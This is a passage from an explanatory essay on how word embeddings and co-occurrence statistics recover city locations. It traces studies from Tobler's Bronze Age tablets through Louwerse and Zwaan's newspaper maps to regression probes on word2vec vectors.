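# Geographic information in word embeddings before large language models, and what it implies for claims of a learned map

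## What is a word vector, and what would it mean to find a map in one?

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near which others, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. From 2009 on, researchers found that such text statistics, computed without maps or coordinates, contain a good deal of geography. Starting from city names alone, they could recover roughly which cities are close together and, later, roughly where each one is on the globe.

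Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has seen *ongchoi* only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* in similar sentences, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

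The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", which became the slogan for this approach. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, found that Firth meant something more modest than later authors took from the line. He was describing meaning by collocation, one of several "modes of meaning", in which habitual neighbours create an "order of mutual expectancy" between words. He also held that words take meaning from the situation in which people use them, including the objects and people present. The American linguist Zellig Harris separately developed a distributional theory based only on relations within language. Computational methods kept the part that a machine can count, which is the words that occur near each other.

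### Counting neighbours

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, usually within a window such as four words to the left and four to the right. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* appears near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. Each word's list of counts is a crude word vector, with one entry for every other word in the vocabulary.

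Church and Hanks (1990) observed in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* that small windows pick out fixed expressions such as *bread and butter*, while larger ones bring out looser relations of meaning. They chose five words as a compromise. Later methods often use larger windows. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted neighbours up to 16 words away on either side and gave closer ones more weight. They found that their results did not depend strongly on these choices.

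Raw counts have an obvious defect, which is that common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance if each were scattered through the text independently:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ ( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) )

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A PMI of zero means that the two words appear together as often as they would by chance. Each additional point means that they appear together twice as often relative to chance, and a negative PMI means that they appear together less often than they would by chance.

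For example, suppose that *Memphis* and *Nashville* each occur in 1 of every 1,000 windows, and *Chicago*, a bigger city that people write about more, occurs in 3 of every 1,000.

| Pair (invented figures) | Expected by chance, per million windows | Observed, per million windows | Observed ÷ expected | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Nashville | 1 | 20 | 20 | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 |
| Memphis and Chicago | 3 | 6 | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 |

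In the raw counts, Memphis appears near Nashville a little over three times as often as near Chicago. After correcting for how often Chicago appears overall, the association with Nashville is ten times as strong. Church and Hanks offered a very rough rule of thumb that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be interesting and the rest generally are not, which would keep Nashville and drop Chicago. They also warned that the score is unstable when counts are small, and ignored any pair they had seen five times or fewer. In a corpus of a million windows, the six co-occurrences of Memphis and Chicago would barely pass this cutoff. Most pairs involving small towns would fall below it, which is a practical reason to expect text to place famous cities better than obscure ones.

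### From counts to vectors

A full table of counts is very large and mostly zeros. The methods that produced the vectors in the geographic experiments all compress it in different ways.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), developed around 1990, starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage of text. Each cell contains the number of times the word occurs in the passage, usually reweighted. LSA then uses singular-value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, to find the few hundred dimensions that best reproduce the table, and discards the rest. A word's vector is its row expressed in those dimensions. Because of this compression, two towns that never appear in the same passage can still have similar vectors if they share passages with the same other words.

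In 2013 a team at Google published word2vec, which never writes out the table. In its best-known version, the program gives every word a vector of random numbers and adjusts the vectors as it moves through the text. When two words appear in the same window, it increases the dot product of their vectors (multiply the lists entry by entry, then add up). For pairs it draws at random, it decreases the dot product. After billions of steps, the dot product of two words provably approximates their PMI, up to a constant. The word2vec vectors that many later studies downloaded were trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and cover three million words and phrases.

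GloVe, from Stanford in 2014, goes back to counting first. It builds the whole co-occurrence table, then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus an adjustment for how common each one is, comes close to the logarithm of their count. The fitting gives very rare pairs little weight, since their counts are noisy. A widely used release draws on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire. (A fourth method, fastText, extends word2vec by also giving vectors to fragments of words.)

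Karkada and colleagues point out that LSA, word2vec and GloVe, despite their differences, learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. This makes them useful for the question of maps, because any geographic information in their vectors must come from pairwise co-occurrence.

These vectors are static, meaning a word has the same vector in every sentence. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives the example of *sharp*, whose vector is identical in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*. Karkada and colleagues found the same problem with the months of the year, where the vector for *May* was out of place because the word is also a verb. Place names often have this problem too. *Memphis* is a city in Tennessee and an ancient capital of Egypt, and its single vector blends the two. For a name of several words, researchers generally average the vectors of the parts,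 which discards the word order and often fails to identify the particular place.

### Activations in a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, also starts with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from the tokens before it. By the middle of the stack, the vector for *Memphis* in a sentence about pharaohs differs from the one in a sentence about blues clubs. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. A transformer therefore produces a vector for every occurrence of every token at every layer, rather than one per word as a static method does.

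An experimenter therefore has to choose which of these vectors stands for a place. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran each place name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and kept the vector at the name's last token in each layer. The last token is the natural choice because the model works from left to right and has processed the whole name only at that point. In Barenholtz's tests with another model, Pythia, 97% of the names broke into more than one token. For those names, the last token's vector at the bottom of the stack represents only a fragment, and later layers have to combine the parts of the name.

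Activations in the Llama-2 models also have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, compared with 300 in the common static vectors, and Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Any of these differences, not only the processing of context, could cause a difference in results between the two kinds of vector.

### Reading something out of a vector

The simplest way to use vectors is to compare them. The standard measure, cosine similarity, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because it ignores length, a word does not score higher just for being common. Using only the *pie* and *computer* columns of the Wikipedia counts above, *cherry* is (442, 2), *strawberry* is (60, 0) and *digital* is (5, 1670). The cosine of *cherry* and *strawberry*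 is almost exactly 1, although *cherry* has about seven times the counts, and the cosine of *cherry* and *digital* is below 0.01.

Cosines measure how similar the vectors of two city names are. To get a latitude from a vector, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It has one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude. Researchers fit the weights on some places with known coordinates, the training items, and then test the probe on held-out places that were not used in the fitting.

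A probe has to be tested on places left out of its training, because with hundreds of weights it can fit almost anything. Karkada and colleagues show this with years instead of places. They trained probes on 60 years to predict the number of a year from its word vector, then tested them on 60 others. When the probe could use as many dimensions as it had training years, its error on those years fell almost to zero and its error on the test years rose sharply.

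Ridge regression is the usual protection against this. It chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the vector of one training place and each row of Y holds its true coordinates. The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand term charges the probe for large weights, and the number λ sets how much. Researchers choose λ by checking different values within the training set.

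The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three held-out cities lie at latitudes 30, 40 and 50, and a probe predicts 32, 40 and 46. The squared errors add up to 20 and the squared distances from the average latitude add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 20/200 = 0.90. A probe that put all three cities at 50 would have squared errors that add up to 500 and an R² of −1.5, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

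A high R² on worldwide data can hide large errors, because the locations are so spread out. If the latitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an R² of 0.90 still leaves a typical error of about 8 degrees, or nearly 900 kilometres, which is roughly the difference in latitude between Paris and Barcelona.

### What counts as recovering geography

People who say they have found geography in word vectors can mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another.

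They may mean that the vectors can be used to work out the *relative layout* of cities, that is, which are near each other and which are far apart, well enough to draw the pattern. Someone still has to rotate the drawing, and perhaps flip it, to match an atlas. Karkada and colleagues point out that if the rate at which two places occur together depends only on the distance between them, rotating or reflecting the whole map leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged.

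Or they may mean *absolute coordinates*, an actual latitude and longitude for each place. A probe can produce these, but only because the researcher trained it on real latitudes and longitudes, which supply the axes. The vectors must still be arranged regularly enough for a weighted sum to convert them into degrees, including for places that were not in the probe's training data.

The third possibility is *membership* of a country or region, which is the easiest to mistake for a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if vectors held a separate signal for each country and no other geography, a linear probe could weight each signal by its country's latitude and longitude, placing every location at the centre of its country. At a coarse scale the result would look like a world map, but all the geometry would have come from the probe's training labels.

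Barenholtz measures how well country alone predicts a place's coordinates, using a comparison predictor that is given each place's true country and always answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places. This country-mean predictor can reach a high R² even though it gives Marseille and Lille the same coordinates. To test whether a probe does better, he subtracts the country averages from both the predicted and true coordinates and correlates the remainders. The country-mean predictor scores zero on this within-country correlation by construction, while a probe that had found a real map should score well above zero.

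In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama-2's activations for tens of thousands of places, which they described as an attempt to "extract an actual map of the world". They concluded that such models have the basic ingredients of a world model, an internal representation of how things in the world are arranged. Researchers had already been extracting geographic information from much simpler text statistics for more than a decade, so the older experiments affect how much we can conclude from the newer ones.

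## Can a map be drawn from counts of how often city names appear together?

The idea is older than word vectors. In 1971 the geographer Waldo Tobler and S. Wineburg published in *Nature* an attempt to find lost Bronze Age towns from the clay tablets that mention them. From about 1940 to 1740 BC, Assyrian merchants ran a network of trading colonies in what is now central Turkey. A scholar had listed 119 town names from their cuneiform tablets, along with the tablets on which each name occurs, but archaeologists did not know where most of the towns had stood. Tobler and Wineburg assumed that towns named on the same tablet were probably closer together than towns that never shared one, so their method did not need tablets that described routes.

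To turn shared tablets into distances, they used the gravity model, a formula that geographers apply to things like marriages and letters between towns:

I = k × P₁ × P₂ / d²

Here I is the amount of interaction between two towns, P₁ and P₂ are their populations, d is the distance between them and k is a constant. Tobler and Wineburg used the number of shared tablets for I and each town's total number of mentions for its population, then solved for d. This correction for size is essentially the one in PMI. Shared mentions divided by the product of the two totals is the ratio inside the PMI logarithm, apart from a constant, so if the gravity model holds,

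PMI = constant − 2 log₂ d

In the invented example of Memphis, the ratio for Nashville was ten times the ratio for Chicago. The gravity model would therefore put Chicago √10 (about 3.2) times as far from Memphis as Nashville is.

After setting aside the dead ends, Tobler and Wineburg had 62 towns on 754 tablets, and only 187 of the 1,891 possible pairs of towns ever shared a tablet. Their map fitted these counts well, but this mostly showed that the counts were consistent with one another. When they compared it with a map that the scholar L. Orlin had drawn by conventional methods, the correlation for the 29 towns on both maps was essentially zero. They called this disappointing, though they pointed out that both maps were speculative. They then took Orlin's 29 positions as correct and used the tablets only to place the other 33 towns. The average probable error was roughly 50 km, but that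 figure depends on the accuracy of Orlin's map.

The approach worked better with more carefully selected data. *The Lost Cities of the Bronze Age*, a much later economics paper, fitted a more elaborate gravity model using only the tablets that explicitly record trade between cities, which someone had to read in the original language. It estimated the locations of 11 lost cities, according to Archaeology's *The Mesopotamian Merchant Files*.

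### Fifty American cities in three newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied the same assumption to places with known locations. They study how people understand language, and they wanted to know whether readers could pick up geography from texts about other subjects. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together".

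They chose the 50 largest cities in the United States, with a few mistakes, such as including Louisville and leaving out Pittsburgh. They sampled three newspapers from 1994 to 1996: 3.0 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, 4.9 million of the *New York Times* and 3.9 million of the *Los Angeles Times*. These samples are small, and many of the cities rarely appear in them. The *Wall Street Journal* sample contains New York 2,403 times, Fresno 6 times and Virginia Beach twice. Direct counts of how often two cities share a paragraph would therefore be mostly zeros.

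Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used LSA, which can compare two cities even if they never appear in the same passage. They built a separate 300-dimensional LSA space for each newspaper and computed the cosine for every pair of cities, which gave a 50-by-50 table. They then had to turn this table into a map and compare it with an atlas.

### From a table of distances to a drawing

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts with a table of distances and looks for a map that would produce them.

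Suppose that the distances between three towns are 3 (A to B), 4 (A to C) and 5 (B to C). On a map with 1 cm per unit of distance, A can go anywhere, and B can go 3 cm from A in any direction. C must then be 4 cm from A and 5 cm from B. Two spots satisfy this, one on each side of the line through A and B, so the distances don't determine which of two mirror-image maps is correct, or which way is up.

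With 50 cities there are 1,225 distances, and distances that come from text contradict one another, so no flat drawing can match them all. MDS looks for the best compromise:

1. Place the 50 points in some starting arrangement.
2. Measure the distance d between each pair of points, and compare it with the distance δ that the table calls for.
3. Summarise the mismatch in one number, the stress. In its simplest form, this is √( Σ(d − δ)² / Σd² ).
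4. Move the points slightly in the direction that reduces the stress, and repeat until it hardly improves.

Louwerse and Zwaan converted their table of cosines to distances by treating each city's 50 cosines as a list and measuring the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between each pair of lists. Two cities are therefore close if they resemble the same other cities to the same degree. The two-dimensional maps accounted for 62% of the variation in these distances for the *Wall Street Journal* and just over half for the other two newspapers. Text similarity between cities reflects much besides location, and a flat map cannot show all of it.

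### Laying the drawing over the atlas

A simple way to score the drawing is to correlate its horizontal positions with longitude and its vertical positions with latitude. The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in one quantity explained by a linear relation with the other. Because this method scores each axis separately, a drawing with exactly the right shape can score badly if it is rotated by 45 degrees.

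Bidimensional regression, a method that Tobler himself later proposed, scores both axes together. It works like laying a transparency over an atlas. You slide the transparency, turn it and enlarge or shrink it until its points lie as close as possible to the true ones. For a city at position (x, y) in the drawing:

predicted longitude = a₁ + b₁x − b₂y

predicted latitude = a₂ + b₂x + b₁y

The two a's shift the drawing, and the two b's together rotate and resize it. The method uses the four values that minimise the total squared distance between predicted and true positions. Its r² is a two-dimensional version of the R² used for probes, with the cities' common centre in place of the average. An affine version with four separate b's can also stretch, slant and flip the drawing, so it never fits worse than the simple version.

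These are Louwerse and Zwaan's results, along with those from two further comparisons described below:

| Source of the estimates | Longitude, r | Latitude, r | Both together, r | Variance explained, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 28% |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 8% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Web phrases, direct counts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10% |
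| 28 students, averaged | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce them with 50 cities, but the maps are still far from accurate. Going by the coordinates in the paper, putting every city at the common centre of the 50 would give an error of about 1,700 km (a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to the distant cities). An r of 0.53 reduces the error to about 1,400 km and an r of 0.28 to about 1,600 km, so the *New York Times* map is barely better than putting every city at the centre.

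With only 50 places, one city can also have a large effect on the result. Honolulu alone accounts for more than a fifth of the variation in longitude. Louwerse and Zwaan checked whether a few cities explained their result by repeating the *Wall Street Journal* comparison on ten random samples of the cities, and got an average r of 0.68. This is higher than the r for all 50, but fitting the same four numbers to fewer points tends to raise r by itself, so the check is less reassuring than it looks. The same problem affects their finding that cities with more mentions are easier to place. In the *New York Times*, r was 0.59 for the 7 most frequent cities and 0.24 for the 33 least frequent. Sparse counts would be expected to lower r, but 7 cities are very few for this kind of fit.

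Louwerse and Zwaan also acknowledged that their method cannot distinguish the true arrangement from one in which north and south, or east and west, have changed places. They could call the first dimension longitude only because they already knew the longitudes and saw that the two correlated. (Recovering the directions from text is a separate problem, which later researchers took up.)

### Datelines, new houses and a trillion words

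Newspaper stories often open with the city and state where the reporter filed them, as in *Memphis, Tenn.*, so LSA could rate Memphis and Nashville as similar simply because both appear next to the name of their state. Louwerse and Zwaan raised this objection themselves and said it would weaken the evidence for their hypothesis without invalidating the result.

To test it, Louwerse and Zwaan counted city names in a Google collection of short phrases from a trillion words of web text, which they estimated was about 250,000 times as much text as the newspaper samples. They counted two cities as co-occurring if both names appeared in the same four- or five-word phrase. State names played no part in the count. The drawing fitted the counts poorly, accounting for only 23% of the variation in distances, but it still resembled the real map (r = 0.32). Datelines therefore cannot be the whole explanation.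 Louwerse and Zwaan used raw counts, without correcting for fame as PMI and the gravity model do, which may be one reason so much text gave such a modest result. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* later used controlled experiments to test whether two names need to appear together at all.

The city names also added noise. In LSA, *New York* had a cosine of 0.88 with *New Orleans* and 0.57 with *a new house*, because all three contain the word *new*. None of the 50 words closest to *Seattle* were among those closest to *Portland*, although the cities are near each other by American standards. Louwerse and Zwaan argued that any correlation was remarkable given this much noise.

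They also looked for geography directly in the LSA vectors, without computing cosines or running MDS. They correlated each of the 300 dimensions with latitude and longitude. The best dimension for each newspaper and axis had an r between 0.27 and 0.49, and it was a different dimension every time. The best of 300 lists of random numbers would probably reach about 0.4 when correlated with the longitudes of 50 cities, so these results are hardly distinguishable from chance. No single entry in the vectors holds a city's longitude, but a linear probe, which combines many entries, might still recover it.

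### Comparing the newspapers with students

All 28 students came from the Memphis area. Each marked the 50 cities on a sheet of paper that showed only a square for the United States and two axes, and Louwerse and Zwaan averaged the positions. Averaging cancels out a lot of individual error, so the average map is probably more accurate than most of the students' own maps.

The students did significantly better than every newspaper on longitude and latitude separately, but the differences were not significant when the two axes were scored together. This is the main support for the paper's claim that the text estimates were "akin to human estimates". The students' joint score is strange, because their map was much better than the *Wall Street Journal*'s on each axis but their joint r was only 0.56 against 0.53. Separate correlations allow each axis its own scale, whereas the simple form of bidimensional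 regression uses one scale for both, so students who drew the country in the wrong proportions would get a lower joint score. This may explain some of the gap between the students' joint and separate scores. Their separate correlations of 0.81 and 0.83 still seem a better guide to what they knew.

Students' estimates of where cities are and estimates from newspaper text seem to share some errors. Louwerse and Zwaan calculated that the newspaper estimates accounted for between 16% and 35% of the variance in where students put the cities. Some of this must arise because both resemble the real map. If that were the only reason, the students' longitudes and those estimated from the *Wall Street Journal* should correlate at about 0.61 × 0.81 = 0.49, but the measured correlation was 0.59. For the *New York Times*, the same calculation gives 0.23, against a measured 0.42. People may learn part of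 their geography from text, as Louwerse and Zwaan suggest, but journalists and students may also just think of cities in the same regional groups.

The number of times a city appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* also correlated with its population, at 0.85, compared with 0.51 for the students' own population estimates.

### China, the Middle East and Middle Earth

In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) repeated the experiment in two other languages. The title refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who handles Chinese text without understanding it. Louwerse and colleagues proposed that such a person could still work out roughly where Chinese cities are.

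For China, they used 86 MB of Chinese books, mostly history, philosophy and economics, and the country's 50 largest cities, two of which they had to drop. The same method gave an r of 0.64 for latitude, 0.33 for longitude and 0.57 for both together, slightly better than the best American newspaper. The first dimension corresponded to latitude here but to longitude in the American drawings, which shows that the axes are arbitrary.

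The Middle East test used 72 MB of Arabic books and news, mostly history and fiction, and covered 50 cities. The correlation (r) between estimated and true positions was 0.41 for latitude, 0.57 for longitude and 0.53 for both together. To measure chance performance, the study paired estimates with true positions at random 1,000 times. The average r was 0.13 in both languages, so the real results are far above chance.

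But the positions that Louwerse and colleagues list for the Middle Eastern cities look much less like a map than these correlations suggest. The paper says the cities are in Arabic-speaking countries, although 19 of them are in Iran and two in Afghanistan. On the second dimension, all 19 Iranian cities have positive values and all 31 others have negative ones. Iran lies east of most of the other cities, so this split is enough to produce a correlation with longitude. Among the Iranian cities alone, the correlation between this dimension and longitude is close to zero (about −0.07). Jeddah in Saudi Arabia and Aleppo in Syria have almost the same position, although they are more than 1,600 km apart. Random pairing cannot detect this problem because it also breaks up the grouping by country.

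The Arabic result is therefore mostly evidence that the text reflects which cities belong together politically. The Chinese and American results are better evidence of relative layout because each set of cities lies within one country, though cities may still cluster by region.

Louwerse and colleagues claimed that a reader who knew the location of one Chinese city, and knew that the other words were city names, could work out where the rest are. One city is too few, because it fixes the drawing's position on the map of China but not its scale or orientation. Tobler and Wineburg had already noted that it takes at least two known places to set the scale and a third to settle the orientation. Louwerse and colleagues did concede that their estimates are relative, and that a reader has to know what at least one of the words refers to.

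Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the method to J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Co-occurrences of city names in the novels predicted the cities' longitude and latitude on the map of Middle Earth. Nobody has been there, so people can have learned its geography only from the books or a map. They compared people who had read the novels with people who had not but had memorised a map, and the two groups placed the cities in very similar positions. According to the summary in Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013), *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*, the map group came closer to the true positions, while the readers' estimates agreed more with the co-occurrence estimates. A novel about a journey is a favourable case, though, because the characters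 generally travel from one place to the next and the text names the places in roughly that order.

It is much less clear whether people rely on these patterns outside the laboratory. Tillman and colleagues showed 93 students pairs of American city names on a screen and asked whether the cities were close together. How often the two names co-occurred on the web helped to predict response times only when their arrangement on the screen contradicted the map, such as Miami above Memphis. When the arrangement matched the map, only the actual distance helped to predict them.

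### Tuning the method and adding known places

In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Recchia and Louwerse (2014) reused the 50 American cities and the three newspapers to see how much of the inaccuracy came from the method. They removed documents that did not mention any of the cities, then varied the minimum document length, the amount of text and the number of LSA dimensions. Dropping the shortest documents helped most, and 200 dimensions worked better than the usual 300. With the best document length, r averaged 0.66 across the newspapers and could exceed 0.6 for each one.

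An r of 0.66 explains 44% of the variance, compared with 28% for the best newspaper in 2009. Some of the gain is probably an artefact. Recchia and Louwerse compared settings by how well they matched the true locations of the same 50 cities used to report the result, and r varied from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the minimum document length. Someone without the map could not have known which setting to choose. They also used an affine regression, which allows more freedom in fitting the drawing to the atlas.

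Their second experiment fixed 49 of the cities at their true coordinates and used a modified form of MDS to place only the remaining one, with its distances to the others taken from its LSA cosines. The fixed cities also determined which way was north. They did this 50 times, once for each city. This resembles how a person who knows most of the map might place a new name they meet in a text. If you read about Hayward in a passage that also mentions Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, you can guess roughly where Hayward is.

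Using known cities raised the best r only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. The main benefit was that r stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 for every minimum document length tested, so the result no longer depended on finding the right setting.

The largest improvement came in a third experiment, in which Recchia and Louwerse changed the method and increased both the amount of text and the number of known places. They collected 1,283 American places with at least 20,000 inhabitants and known coordinates, leaving out any that shared a name with another such place or were also words in the official Scrabble dictionary. They then used the trillion-word web collection to estimate the positions of the 50 cities as follows:

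1. Compute the PMI between the unknown city and each of the 1,283 known places, counting the two names as co-occurring when they appear in the same four- or five-word phrase.
2. Take the k known places with the highest PMI.
3. Find the city closest to this group as a whole, and discard any of the k places that are more than 600 miles from it.
4. Average the latitudes and longitudes of the places that remain.

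For k between 1 and 20, r ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, and the average error was smallest at k = 10. An r of 0.91 corresponds to 83% of the variance explained and, by the same rough conversion, an error of about 700 km, compared with about 1,250 km for the tuned LSA maps and 1,600 km for the *New York Times* map of 2009. These averages give extra weight to the worst cases, so the error for a typical city may be much smaller. The estimates also had a median correlation of 0.77 with the maps drawn by individual Memphis students, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for text alone.

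Recchia and Louwerse warned against concluding that PMI works better than LSA, because the third experiment used far more text and far more known places than the other two. They offered the third experiment as proof that co-occurrence counts can locate a city accurately if the coordinates of enough other cities are known. In this procedure the counts are used only to choose which known places to average, and every latitude and longitude comes from the list of coordinates.

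## How accurately can a regression on word vectors predict coordinates, distances and borders?

In their last experiment, Recchia and Louwerse placed a city by averaging the coordinates of the known places it co-occurs with most. A regression, the usual form of linear probe, uses known coordinates only to fit its weights, and then predicts a new city's location from that city's vector alone.

A regression can also ignore most of what a vector contains, by giving it weights near zero, and rely on whatever varies with location. Multidimensional scaling draws its map from overall similarity, so it tends to place two cities that share a language or an industry too close together.

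### Facts about countries and cities

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to predict coordinates and hundreds of other facts from word vectors. Word vectors capture degrees of similarity well, for example that Italy is more like Spain than like Germany. The researchers wanted to know whether a simple model could also extract specific facts from them, such as Italy's population.

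The facts came from Freebase, a public database that lists attributes and values for millions of places, people and organisations. The data covered 260 countries, including a few that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia, and 1,645 cities. Each country had up to 707 numerical attributes, many of them the same quantity in different years, and 247 yes-or-no attributes. The cities had fewer of both. A country's coordinates can be those of its capital. For example, the Freebase entry for Germany gives 52.52° N, 13.38° E, which is in the middle of Berlin.

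The vectors came from a downloaded word2vec set with 1,000 numbers per entry, trained on 100 billion words of news. Each vector represents a named entity, such as a particular city, rather than a word, which should reduce confusion between places that share a name.

Gupta and colleagues used 60% of the places for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. That left 52 test countries and 329 test cities. For each attribute they fitted a separate logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

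prediction = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b))

For a yes-or-no attribute, the output is the probability of a yes. For a numerical attribute, they rescaled the true values to run from 0 to 1. They chose the design using the countries and then applied it unchanged to the cities.

Gupta and colleagues scored predictions of numerical attributes by rank error. Suppose Germany has 80 million people, Spain 36 million and the Netherlands 17 million. A prediction of 56 million for Spain is badly wrong, but Spain still ranks second, so the rank error is zero. A prediction of 16 million would put Spain third, for a rank error of one. Gupta and colleagues ranked each test country among all the countries, took the median rank error for each attribute and divided it by the length of the list. A score of 0.10 means the median error is 10% of the list's length.

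Gupta and colleagues compared the model with a baseline that always predicts the training average, or the more common answer for a yes-or-no attribute. They also estimated an upper bound by fitting the same regression to the Freebase attributes, so the correct answer was already among the inputs. Even that model made errors on numerical attributes, which they blame on the strong correlations between attributes.

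For countries, the rank error averaged over all numerical attributes was 0.35 for the baseline, 0.22 for the word vectors and 0.14 for the upper bound. For cities the figures were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.21. Accuracy on the yes-or-no attributes rose from 86% to 90% for countries and from 97% to 99% for cities. Gupta and colleagues summarise these results as an error reduction of about 30%. The baseline reaches 97% for cities because most of their yes-or-no attributes are facts such as whether the city lies in one particular county, and "no" is nearly always right.

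### Why coordinates came out best

Latitude and longitude had the lowest error of any group of numerical attributes. These are some of the results for countries:

| Attribute | Rank error, word vectors | Rank error, baseline | Countries with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 | 250 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 | 172 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 | 178 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 | 205 |
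| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 | 157 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 | 202 |
| Numerical ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 | 220 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 | 61 |
| Average rainfall | 0.50 | 0.38 | 4 |

An error of 0.07 means that a typical test country was about 17 places out in a ranking of 250.

Gupta and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by what they call contextual support, which is whether people write differently about places with different values of the attribute. Luxembourg appears near words like *broadband* and *rich* more often than India does, so the text reflects GDP per person. It reflects total GDP less, since India and China have large economies mainly because they are large countries. A database can store any two of GDP, population and GDP per person and compute the third, but a regression on word vectors predicts GDP per person much better than the other two.

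The regression fails most clearly on numeric ISO country codes. These are three-digit numbers in roughly alphabetical order of country name, and nothing about life in a country depends on them. A corpus might well include the sentence "The numeric ISO code for Spain is 724", but that one sentence would have almost no effect on the vector for "Spain", which summarises all the contexts in which the word occurs.

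The regression predicted calling codes well, although they look just as arbitrary, because they follow geography. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly in Africa, those beginning with 3 in southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe. A regression can therefore predict a number that hardly anyone discusses if it correlates with something people do discuss. The same caution applies to latitude. Countries at similar latitudes often share a climate, a level of income or a colonial history, and a good score does not show which of these the regression used.

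The other cause of failure was missing data. There were rainfall figures for only four countries, and few founding dates. The model also did poorly on form of government, where Freebase uses overlapping labels such as "republic" and "parliamentary system" that news text does not clearly distinguish.

### From coordinates to distances

Gupta and colleagues then used the predicted coordinates to compute the distance between every pair of test places and correlated these distances with the true ones. For comparison, they also correlated the true distances with the cosines between the original vectors, a measure that needs no training.

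| | Cosine of the vectors | Distance from predicted coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | −0.45 | 0.88 |
| Countries | −0.36 | 0.49 |

The cosine correlations are negative because places that are close together tend to have high cosines. For cities, the regression nearly doubled the strength of the correlation by discarding similarity unrelated to distance. Judged by cosine, German and Spanish cities were much too far apart, and cities within either country were slightly too close together. This distortion disappeared in the predicted coordinates. Mexican and Spanish cities were too close together by both methods, but much less so after the regression.

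The result for countries is weak, considering how well the regression ranked their latitudes and longitudes. There were only 156 training countries, compared with 987 cities, and a few badly misplaced countries can make the results wrong for many pairs. Gupta and colleagues report that the model put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean. They interpret this as a cultural error that moves little-known islands towards famous beautiful ones, such as the Seychelles and Mauritius. They also found Central American countries shifted towards South America.

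The result for the islands may have a more mundane explanation. Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific, so neighbouring islands can have longitudes with opposite signs. If a regression detects that a place is a Pacific island and predicts roughly the average longitude of such islands, the prediction can be far from all of them. For example, the average of five islands at 170° E and two at 170° W is 73° E, in the Indian Ocean.

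### Sixteen sets of vectors on one globe

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, avoided this problem by predicting positions on a sphere. They converted each city's latitude φ and longitude λ to a point in three dimensions:

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

They then fitted a ridge regression from the word vector to these three numbers. The predicted point usually falls a little above or below the Earth's surface, so they moved it onto the surface before measuring the error in kilometres. Nearby islands on either side of the 180° line are also close together in these coordinates.

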